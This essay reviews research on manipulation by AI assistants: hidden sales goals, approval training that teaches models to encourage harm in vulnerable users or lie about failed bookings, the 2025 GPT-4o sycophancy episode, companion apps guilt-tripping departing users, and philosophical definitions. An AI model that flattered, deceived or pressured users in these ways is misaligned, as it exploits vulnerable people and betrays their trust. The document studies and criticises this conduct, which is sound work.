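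Some people volunteered that the agent seemed to have an ulterior motive. In financial decisions, 16 of the 76 people who had talked to a manipulative agent said this, including 11 who had talked to the one with listed tactics. In emotional decisions, 7 of the 78 who had talked to a manipulative agent did, as did one of the 39 who had talked to the neutral agent. The tactics therefore seem to have made people more suspicious of the agent in financial decisions without making it more persuasive.

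These counts probably understate how many people were suspicious, because the researchers looked for mentions of motives in answers to a general question about participants' impressions instead of asking about motives directly. The difference between financial and emotional decisions could simply be because people know that someone profits when they buy a fitness tracker but find it hard to think who would profit from a quarrel between friends. An assistant that sells financial products to grieving people combines an obvious commercial motive with an emotional conversation, and the study doesn't show which would affect suspicion more.

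In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias. Only 22.3 per cent of those who had talked to a persuading chatbot said yes, and only 14.6 per cent did when the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent. Those who noticed bias usually knew which books the chatbot had been promoting. Salvi and colleagues combined noticing bias and identifying the promoted books into a single detection score, which was 17.9 per cent for the persuading chatbot, 9.5 per cent for the one hiding its intent, and 35.1 per cent with warnings and labels.

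Hiding the intent reduced sponsored choices by about 20 percentage points, mainly because the chatbot described the books in a less one-sided way. The researchers ran the two versions a few weeks apart, so differences between the groups of participants could explain part of the gap. Still, an operator that wanted to go unnoticed for years might have to accept a smaller effect on each customer.

Telling people about the sponsorship did not protect them much. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent with warnings and labels was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 pp. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not connect it to how the chatbot argued. After the researchers explained everything, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell by about 5 pp in each persuasion group, including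 the one that had seen the labels.

Participants in the DeepMind study also tended to credit the model with good intentions. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 in finance, where the model had the largest effect on beliefs, and just under 3 in health, where it had the smallest. People may be more easily persuaded by an adviser they believe is on their side. But the topics differed in many other ways, and a model may seem better intentioned because it argues well.

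A better way to measure suspicion is to ask participants, before revealing the assistant's goal, what they think it was trying to achieve. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) includes such a question. All participants talk to the same manipulative agent, but some are randomly assigned an interface that marks manipulative tactics in the conversation. Participants judge the advice again after learning the agent's hidden incentive. The design can show whether marking tactics helps people resist them. Marking may work less well when the agent steers people by saying too little about an alternative, because a short, neutral description doesn't look like a tactic.

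### The same hidden goal with and without attunement

To find out what attunement contributes, researchers would need to vary it separately from the goal. Four groups of savers could each talk to a different version of an assistant. Two versions would try to find the account that suited the customer, and two would covertly promote the five-year product. Within each pair, one version would write plainly and the other would also respond to how the person seemed to feel. The table shows invented figures for the share of each group that chooses the five-year product.

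| Assistant's goal | Plain | Attuned |
|---|---|---|
| Find what suits the customer | 20% | 18% |
| Covertly promote the five-year product | 45% | 55% |

Here the hidden goal raises the share of people who choose the five-year product by 25 percentage points when the assistant writes plainly. Attunement raises that share by another 10 points when the assistant is covertly steering, but lowers it slightly when the assistant is honest. This would mean that attunement helps the assistant achieve whichever goal it has. If attunement also raised the share when the assistant was honest, the explanation might instead be that people who feel comforted are readier to settle a decision, whatever the adviser wants.

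Sabour and colleagues had about 40 people per group. Measuring the 10-percentage-point difference to within 5 points either way would take about 760 people in each of the two hidden-goal groups. Comparing that difference with the effect of attunement on honest advice, to the same precision, would take about 1,200 people in each of the four groups.

The two hidden-goal assistants would also have to give the same facts and caveats about both accounts, so that sympathy didn't replace information. But a sympathetic assistant may influence people partly by leaving out unwelcome details, so a second experiment could let the model choose which facts to give, and researchers could record what it left out.

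Asking all four groups to identify the assistant's goal would show whether attunement hides it. Attunement might make people less suspicious, or it might make them more suspicious, since some customers would wonder why a savings website was offering condolences.

Such an experiment could not ethically put a bereaved person's inheritance at risk. It could use small sums and let participants reverse their choice after learning the assistant's goal. Researchers could recruit people with ordinary money worries, but they would have good reason to exclude anyone in acute grief. They would therefore have to extrapolate even a clear result to someone in the saver's position.

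## How engagement and user approval can turn warmth into a means

In the experiments on concealed goals, researchers wrote the goal into the assistant's instructions. A savings website could end up with much the same assistant just by keeping whichever version did best on a metric such as approval ratings or accounts opened.

### Selection by a measured signal

A company can't easily measure whether a conversation did a user good, but it can measure whether she tapped a thumbs-up, how long she stayed and whether she came back the next day. These signals usually reflect whether the conversation helped her, since people tend to approve of clear, accurate help and return for more of it. But when she would be better off hearing something unwelcome, or closing the app and going to bed, a reply that pleases her may score higher than a more helpful one.

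Suppose that a share p of users are vulnerable, meaning here that they approve more of a reply that is bad for them. If O is the average approval a model gets from ordinary users and V is the average approval it gets from vulnerable ones, then:

expected reward = (1 − p) × O + p × V

Training changes the model's replies so as to raise this sum. Users' welfare counts only so far as it shows up in their approval.

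At a hypothetical savings website, 5 per cent of customers are vulnerable. A candid reply to a customer points out that a five-year commitment is hard to undo and suggests waiting, while a soothing one tells her to trust her instinct and enjoy the peace of mind. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the assistant does | Approval from ordinary customers | Approval from vulnerable customers | Expected approval |
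|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 40% | 78.0% |
| Soothing with everyone | 70% | 90% | 71.0% |
| Soothing only with vulnerable customers | 80% | 90% | 80.5% |

An assistant that is candid with everyone, for example, has an expected approval of 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78. The assistant with the best score is candid with most customers but soothes the people whom soothing harms. It scores 2.5 points higher, and on a company's chart that would look like any other modest improvement.

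To get that lead, the assistant needs some clue to who is vulnerable. Without one it must treat everyone alike, and candour then earns more approval overall as long as fewer than one customer in six is vulnerable. That threshold depends on how much ordinary customers dislike the soothing reply. If soothing lowered their approval by only 1 point instead of 10, it would earn more approval overall than candour once about 2 per cent of customers were vulnerable.

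Product testing can select replies in the same way without any training. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that does better on a chosen measure. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, compares this to a step of reinforcement learning, because the company keeps a change only if it improves the measure, whatever the developers' reason for making it. Both methods select in the same direction, but A/B testing selects less strongly because it chooses among a handful of versions, while reinforcement learning can compare many thousands of replies.

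Meta has combined the two methods to develop the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel*. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained a reward model on their rankings. It trained other models on users' behaviour to predict whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help choose which replies to train the characters on. Meta then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent on a measure of its depth.

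Meta's engineers stated openly that their goal was engagement. They also tried to stop the reward model from favouring superficial features, for example by discarding pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis. But a week of engagement figures can't show whether people wrote more because the characters cheered them up or because they found it hard to stop.

### Simulated users who reward the wrong thing

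Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on user approval would lead it to single out vulnerable people. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

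The simulated users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, tried to book tickets, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. When all of them rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

Not everyone who confides in a chatbot rewards harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of vulnerable users who did in the therapy conversations. The model received a short description of each user, which implied that the vulnerable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with everyone else.

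The targeting also appeared when the user descriptions differed in something other than gullibility. Real users don't come with descriptions, but their messages reveal a lot about them. A model that can tell someone is lonely or frightened could use that clue to comfort her or to predict which bad advice she will approve of. The experiment did not test whether models pick up such clues from a person's mood.

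Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk customers out of travelling, with lines such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

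Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the targeting. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests contained nothing resembling a vulnerable user. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. The text does show that a model can use caring language while encouraging someone to harm himself.

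The experiment shows that models can learn to exploit a weakness in the feedback they are trained on. It does not show how many real people have that weakness, because the researchers' prompts determined what the simulated users would reward. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that compete for simulated audiences, suggests that real users might reduce the problem because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. That safeguard would probably work better against false bookings than against false comfort, because a traveller eventually discovers that she has no ticket, while someone wrongly told that her anger at a friend is justified may never find out.

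### When the model can't tell who wants approval

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what a model learns when users' wishes are hidden from it. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, in which a model talks to simulated users and is rewarded for how good they feel at the end. In the method's usual pool, 24.6 per cent of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with that share set at 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 per cent. Each copy then replied to 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum Cheng and colleagues had used, where people ask whether they behaved badly.

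Before this training, the model told 34 per cent of the posters who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without approval-seekers left that figure almost unchanged. When approval-seekers were included, it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share of the pool. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but it endorsed both groups more often.

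Endorsement rose almost as much when posters at fault asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11.1 points) as when they made no such request (12.7 points). A few approval-seekers in the training pool had therefore changed the model's answers even to people who asked for honesty.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved much as Williams and colleagues had found, endorsing at least 96 per cent of the posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and becoming stricter with the others. The two studies are consistent because a model learns to target approval-seekers when it can recognise them and becomes more lenient with all users when it can't. Users who wanted candour did little to correct this leniency because the model rarely contradicted anyone in training, so they had few chances to reward it for doing so.

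Standard tests missed this change as well. Sycophancy scores stayed within about 4 points of the original model's, and scores on an empathy test showed no pattern. A measure that counts any warm reply as validating, even one that also says the poster was at fault, did not rise either. The model had changed which behaviour it endorsed while sounding about as sympathetic as before.

The main experiment used one small model and one kind of simulated user. Zhang and colleagues also examined six empathetic models that other developers had released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. However, the released models differ from their predecessors in other ways too. The researchers had predicted the effect in advance for two models, but only one clearly showed it.

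Models can also single out distressed people without any training on their feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), researchers gave 15 models an operator's goal and varied what customers disclosed. Fourteen models followed the goal. When the researchers stated it outright, the nine open-source models exploited customers who disclosed distress 6.7 percentage points more often than matched customers who did not. The difference was 10.4 points for customers under financial strain, and 14.5 points where the operator wanted to sell something more expensive or faster.

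This result resembles the bereaved saver's case, because models with the same sales goal put more pressure on customers who sounded upset. It covers only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how many customers would have given in. It also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent one, pushed the operator's goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

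On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

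The model looked good in OpenAI's automated pre-launch tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. Users liked it in a small A/B test. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of users' positive signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to this version than to the others.

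This is the clearest public case of a company selecting an overly agreeable model through user approval, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the company has not published a comparison of the same update with and without them. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't say that it trained the model on how often people came back, though whether they came back daily seems to have mattered when the company chose among finished versions.

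OpenAI changed the system prompt within days to limit the damage, then restored an earlier version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before launch, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

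Measuring long-term satisfaction should identify replies that people later regret, but it is less likely to identify those they never regret, such as years of reassurance that their quarrels are always someone else's fault. User feedback did help end this episode, because many users complained about the flattery within days. They might not have complained if the model had been only slightly too agreeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and that these included the version the company had just restored.

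The commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October 2025, according to the same investigation, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### What companion apps write when people say goodbye

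Companion apps offer artificial friends and partners, so they depend even more than general assistants on time spent in conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

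In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to farewells used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, used none. The paper's abstract gives the 37 per cent as a share of all 1,200 farewells, but with Flourish included the figure would be about 31 per cent.

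To test whether the tactics worked, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with a line based on one of five tactics. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results.

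| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 15.5% | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint, in role-play | 13.4% | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
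| Claim that leaving would hurt the companion | 21.1% | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

The researchers did not test the remaining tactic, which was to carry on as if the user had not said goodbye. It made up 3.2 per cent of the manipulative replies.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after the most effective line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." That line kept people for another 82 seconds on average. An extra minute or so can matter to an app that can gain it every day, but the effect is smaller than the multiple suggests.

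The comparison also has weaknesses. The neutral reply wished the user a calm and peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while several of the manipulative replies asked a question or promised more. An honest question might also have kept people talking. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave.

Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint at something more raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change how much people expected to enjoy continuing. Its effect was the same after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on building rapport, at least over such short periods. Other tactics kept people talking partly by annoying them. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters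 repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, and one reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough."

A later summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people who perceived an intention to manipulate them were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. That offers some protection, but only to people who notice the manipulation. In the experiment with the imaginary app, people who read the hint at something more rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet their intention to stop using the app did not rise. The data are consistent with an increase of at most 3 or 4 points, whereas clinging or pleading raised that intention by more than 20 points. If real users behave as these participants said they would, a company that selected replies for long-term retention might drop the pleading but would have no reason to drop the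 hint.

The audit shows what the apps write, but not whether anyone designed them to write it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the lines come from developers' instructions, training for engagement or side effects of other training. The lines could also come from fiction and role-play in the pretraining data, where lovers often protest at partings. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters shown on the screen. If clingy characters attract more conversation, popularity alone could bring them to the top of the list. Philosophers disagree about whether an influence that nobody intended can be manipulation.

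The researchers take Flourish's clean record as support for their view that an app's purpose affects how it responds to a goodbye. The record does show that a companion app can let users leave freely. But with only one such app, the difference could also come from its underlying model or the kind of characters it offers.

These farewell lines are also mostly emotional appeals rather than attunement. "I exist solely for you, remember?" responds to the goodbye but not to any feeling the user has expressed. A more attuned companion might offer to stay up with a user who sounds lonely. That offer could keep her talking longer than a plea would and provoke less anger, but the study did not test replies of this kind.

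### When people stay because it helps

People also return to things that do them good. OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times that the company watches whether users come back because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". If a companion eases someone's loneliness, frequent use may reflect that benefit, and a company that selects for engagement would then be selecting for something its users need.

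There is evidence that companions can have this effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also worked on, reports that loneliness fell in one experiment, then describes a study in which people talked to the same chatbot every day for a week. That study had a control group that did not use the chatbot, which makes it a much better test than asking existing users whether their companion helps. But it can't show whether a phone call or a diary would have worked as well, and a week is too short to show whether people begin to see less of each other.

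Studies of longer use are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Neither result proves that heavy use causes harm, since people who are already isolated or unhappy may use chatbots more. But in the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking model produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health.

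These findings need not conflict. A conversation with an AI companion can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening while taking up time she might have spent calling her sister. The company would count the hour as engagement in either case. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to companions that differ in how strongly they are designed to prolong conversations, then track for several months how lonely people feel and how often they see friends.

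## Accounts of what makes an influence manipulative

A model trained on user approval can learn to soothe people whom soothing harms, even though nobody told it to. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether this behavior counts depends on the definition. Most accept that manipulation is neither rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, nor coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. But charm, flattery and dressing well also fall outside both categories, and not all of them seem manipulative.

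The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from the question of what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Few philosophers make wrongness part of the definition, although the word is an accusation in everyday speech. For example, an interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to learn where she has hidden a bomb seems to manipulate her, but he may be right to do so.

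### Fitting and unfitting emotions

Influence that works on feelings is not always manipulative, since it includes most consolation and a good deal of moral argument. To explain where emotional influence goes wrong, Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers inside another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and it should hold a person's attention only when it is relevant. A desire should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the facts and make things stand out in proportion to how much they matter.

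Fear of an approaching tornado meets both conditions for emotions, because the danger is real and the fear directs attention to it. Grief after a death is just as fitting. Noggle gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail to make a listener sad enough to give the children's suffering its proper weight. He does not count this as manipulation, because it moves the listener's feelings towards the ideal setting.

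Manipulators stir up emotions that don't fit the situation or the decision at hand. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her when the situation calls only for disappointment. In another, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious. Jill's worry may be entirely reasonable, but Jack manipulates her by using it to influence a decision that has nothing to do with her job.

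The bereaved saver is in a similar position to Jill. Her grief is fitting, and so is her wish to get one thing settled. An assistant that acknowledges these feelings does not move anything away from its ideal setting. It would do that only if it presented her wish as a reason to lock the money away for five years. Her wish is not a reason to choose that option, because an easy-access account would settle the matter just as well.

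Noggle concedes that there is no agreed standard for which emotion fits a situation. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a slight deserves anger or only annoyance. They could also disagree about whether a widow's wish for closure, five weeks after her spouse's death, is a reason to decide now or to wait.

### Bypassing or undermining reason

On the simplest account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning altogether. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, which it almost certainly doesn't. But a guilt trip or a teenager's nagging leaves the target free to think the matter over, and people commonly call both manipulative. Counting every influence other than rational argument as manipulation would include far too much, such as dressing up for a job interview or asking someone to imagine being treated the way she treats others.

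The definition that Akbulut and colleagues used in Google DeepMind's experiments falls between these extremes. It covers deliberately circumventing someone's capacity to reason and "depreciating" it, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that manipulators usually need their target's reasoning. They interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons so that her own thinking leads her where they want.

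This describes the saver well. She starts from a wish that really is hers and reasons her way to a product that seems to satisfy it. It is harder to say which reasons an honest influence has to respect. The assistant has appealed to one of her reasons if only those she recognizes count, but it has led her away from her reasons if they include facts she hasn't considered, such as a roof repair due next year.

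Moti Gorin argues that manipulation need not damage anyone's reasoning. He imagines a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they happen to win votes. The voters reason well from good premises, yet Gorin thinks she manipulates them. The example is better at showing a fault in the politician than a wrong to the voters, since they received everything honest persuasion would have given them. But it raises the question of whether manipulation lies in what happens to the target or in how the influencer chooses her methods.

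Sarah Buss questions the idea that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own life. Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that people value many relationships that involve some manipulation, especially courtship. One reply is that someone with false information is less able to achieve her goals, even if she chooses freely. This reply seems right if the saver mistakenly believes that she can withdraw early.

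Buss's argument about courtship may not extend to chatbots, even if she is right about courtship. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. One of his concerns is scale. An assistant on a savings website can use the same charm on every customer, whereas a suitor charms one person and has feelings of his own at stake.

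### Leading someone astray

Noggle's own definition is one of several known as trickery accounts. He holds that acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he draws Othello's attention to a misplaced handkerchief and stirs up a jealousy that would be fitting only if Desdemona were unfaithful. The account explains how someone can manipulate with true statements, as an assistant might by warning that the easy-access rate could fall without mentioning the risks of a five-year lock.

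Open pressure is harder for the account to explain. A teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody, and the parent who gives in need not believe or feel anything inappropriate. In 2025, Noggle broadened the account so that manipulation induces a mistake of some kind, and he counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake. The broader account covers a parent who gives in knowing that she should refuse, but not one who calmly decides that buying the phone is worth it to end the nagging.

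In his 1996 paper, Noggle also measures the ideal settings by the influencer's own standards. He compares manipulation to lying, since someone who says something false that he believes is mistaken but isn't a liar. He adds that a rule against manipulation is useful only if people can tell when they are breaking it, and they can know their own standards better than anyone else's. He accepts that, on this view, a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority does not manipulate his listeners, although he may do something worse. By the same reasoning, a salesman doesn't manipulate widows if he honestly believes that every widow should lock away her inheritance.

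Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the salesman's sincerity would not excuse him. Such a standard also suits AI better, because it applies even when nobody can say what the influencer believes.

Anne Barnhill's version of the trickery account adds that manipulation makes people fall short in ways that are not in their self-interest, either typically or in the particular situation. But manipulation sometimes helps its target. Suppose a woman who has left an abusive partner is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, and the friend may have acted rightly overall, but an honest way of helping would still have been preferable. Because of such cases, few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. A website that tricks the saver into choosing a product could therefore have wronged her even if the product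 happens to suit her.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their account of online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that the influence works by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. A website that detected customers' grief and used it to time its offers would be a clear example.

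*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This account suits experimenters, who can write a secret goal into an assistant's instructions and reveal it afterwards. But a hidden objective differs from a hidden influence. A customer may know that a salesman wants her money without noticing how he is getting it, or she may notice his flattery without guessing its purpose.

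Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that some manipulation isn't hidden. In one of his examples, from Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Gorin, an office worker is competing for promotion with a colleague who is recovering from alcoholism. The worker drinks in front of the colleague, offers drinks and praises the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his aim. On a bad day, the colleague relapses.

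Defenders of the hidden-influence account could reclassify such cases as persuasion or coercion. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) hold that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Gorin's example fits neither description, because the colleague knew what was going on and didn't want it, but could have refused every drink.

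Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to her pride, on this account he hasn't manipulated her. This isn't a serious problem by itself, because a fraud that the victim sees through is still an attempted fraud. Klenk's practical worry is more persuasive: if manipulation disappears once people notice it, governments may prefer to teach customers to be vigilant rather than restrain the companies that target them.

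### Pressure short of coercion

On one view, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. For example, a patient may take a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but he wants to stay on good terms. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King classed this kind of influence as manipulation in an early philosophical account. The view easily explains why nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail are manipulative, and it also covers a companion app's claim that the user's goodbye will hurt it.

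The pressure account doesn't explain Iago, who works mainly by deception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most of its proponents claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people. Joel Rudinow therefore combined the two ideas, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This either-or definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why deception and pressure both count as manipulation.

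Warmth can create mild pressure, since people often find it harder to disappoint someone who has been kind to them. An attuned assistant might benefit from that reluctance without mentioning it. But if any such pressure were enough for manipulation, every favour asked of a friend would be manipulative, and proponents of the pressure account have not clearly said how much pressure makes an influence manipulative.

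### Carelessness about reasons

In Klenk's own account, trickery and pressure are alike in how the manipulator chooses a method. A person acts manipulatively if and only if she aims to make someone do, think or feel something by some method and disregards whether that method reveals to him any reasons he may have for it. Iago and the nagging teenager both use whatever works, and so does Gorin's politician, who would drop her sound arguments if slogans won more votes.

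In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk calls this attitude indifference, since "carelessness" wrongly suggests that manipulators are lazy. He also no longer requires an intention. An influence can have a function even if no individual intended it. For example, a page that makes a subscription hard to cancel can have the function of keeping customers. Similarly, YouTube's "watch next" feature selects videos to hold viewers' attention. It may recommend an extremist video because it is likely to hold their attention, not because it gives them any reason to watch it.

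The account's main weakness is that it covers so much. It includes a parent who distracts a toddler from a knife and a passer-by who speaks slowly to calm someone who is panicking, since neither usually cares whether the influence reveals any reasons. Klenk accepts the example of parents because he treats manipulation as morally neutral and often permissible. But then calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong, so the saver still wouldn't know whether the assistant wronged her.

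Some attunement does reveal reasons. If the assistant tells the saver that it makes sense to want one thing settled after so much change, it gives her a reason to regard her feeling as normal, but no reason to prefer a five-year product to an easy-access one. On Klenk's account, the same sentence could therefore be honest as emotional support and manipulative as a way of selling to her.

Other philosophers doubt that any single definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none strictly necessary, that influences can have to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

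### Whether a model needs an intention

Noggle's 1996 account applies only to someone who tries to lead another person astray. If a language model can't try to do anything, it can't manipulate in his sense. But people also seem to manipulate without a conscious plan. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, and the gifts make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that intending to get someone to do what one wants, while being reckless about how, is enough for manipulation, and that the manipulator need not be aware of that intention.

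These examples weaken the case that manipulation requires a conscious intention, but they do not show that it can happen without any mental state. Joan still has motives, even if she hides them from herself. To apply the idea of intention to AI, researchers have to replace motives with something they can observe or infer.

Carroll and colleagues propose four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can check for one by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a change in the person. For an assistant trained on customers' ratings, one such path is:

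soothing reply → customer's relief → thumbs-up → reward

An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to learn the rewarded behaviour, for example because it has too little data, and a model may manipulate without an incentive by imitating characters in novels. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent as a criterion. They ascribe intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this does not imply that the system has a mind. The criterion is meant to separate systematic manipulation from accidents, such as a manipulative reply that a system tries once at random during training.

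Hal Ashton's version of this test has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. An assistant that soothes grieving customers and is candid with everyone else clearly has alternatives. Foresight is much harder to establish. The model may predict that a soothing reply will please the customer, or it may simply have acquired a habit of writing such replies. Its written reasoning is weak evidence, since the approval-trained models in Williams and colleagues' experiments almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

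The fourth condition is also unclear once training has ended. If the company has fixed the model's settings, a thumbs-up no longer changes them, so it is hard to say how the customer's approval benefits the model. Another test that Carroll and colleagues discuss is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A fixed model might go on soothing customers long after they had stopped liking it, but the company would notice the falling ratings and retrain the model. The model and the company's training process therefore pass the test together, although the model alone does not.

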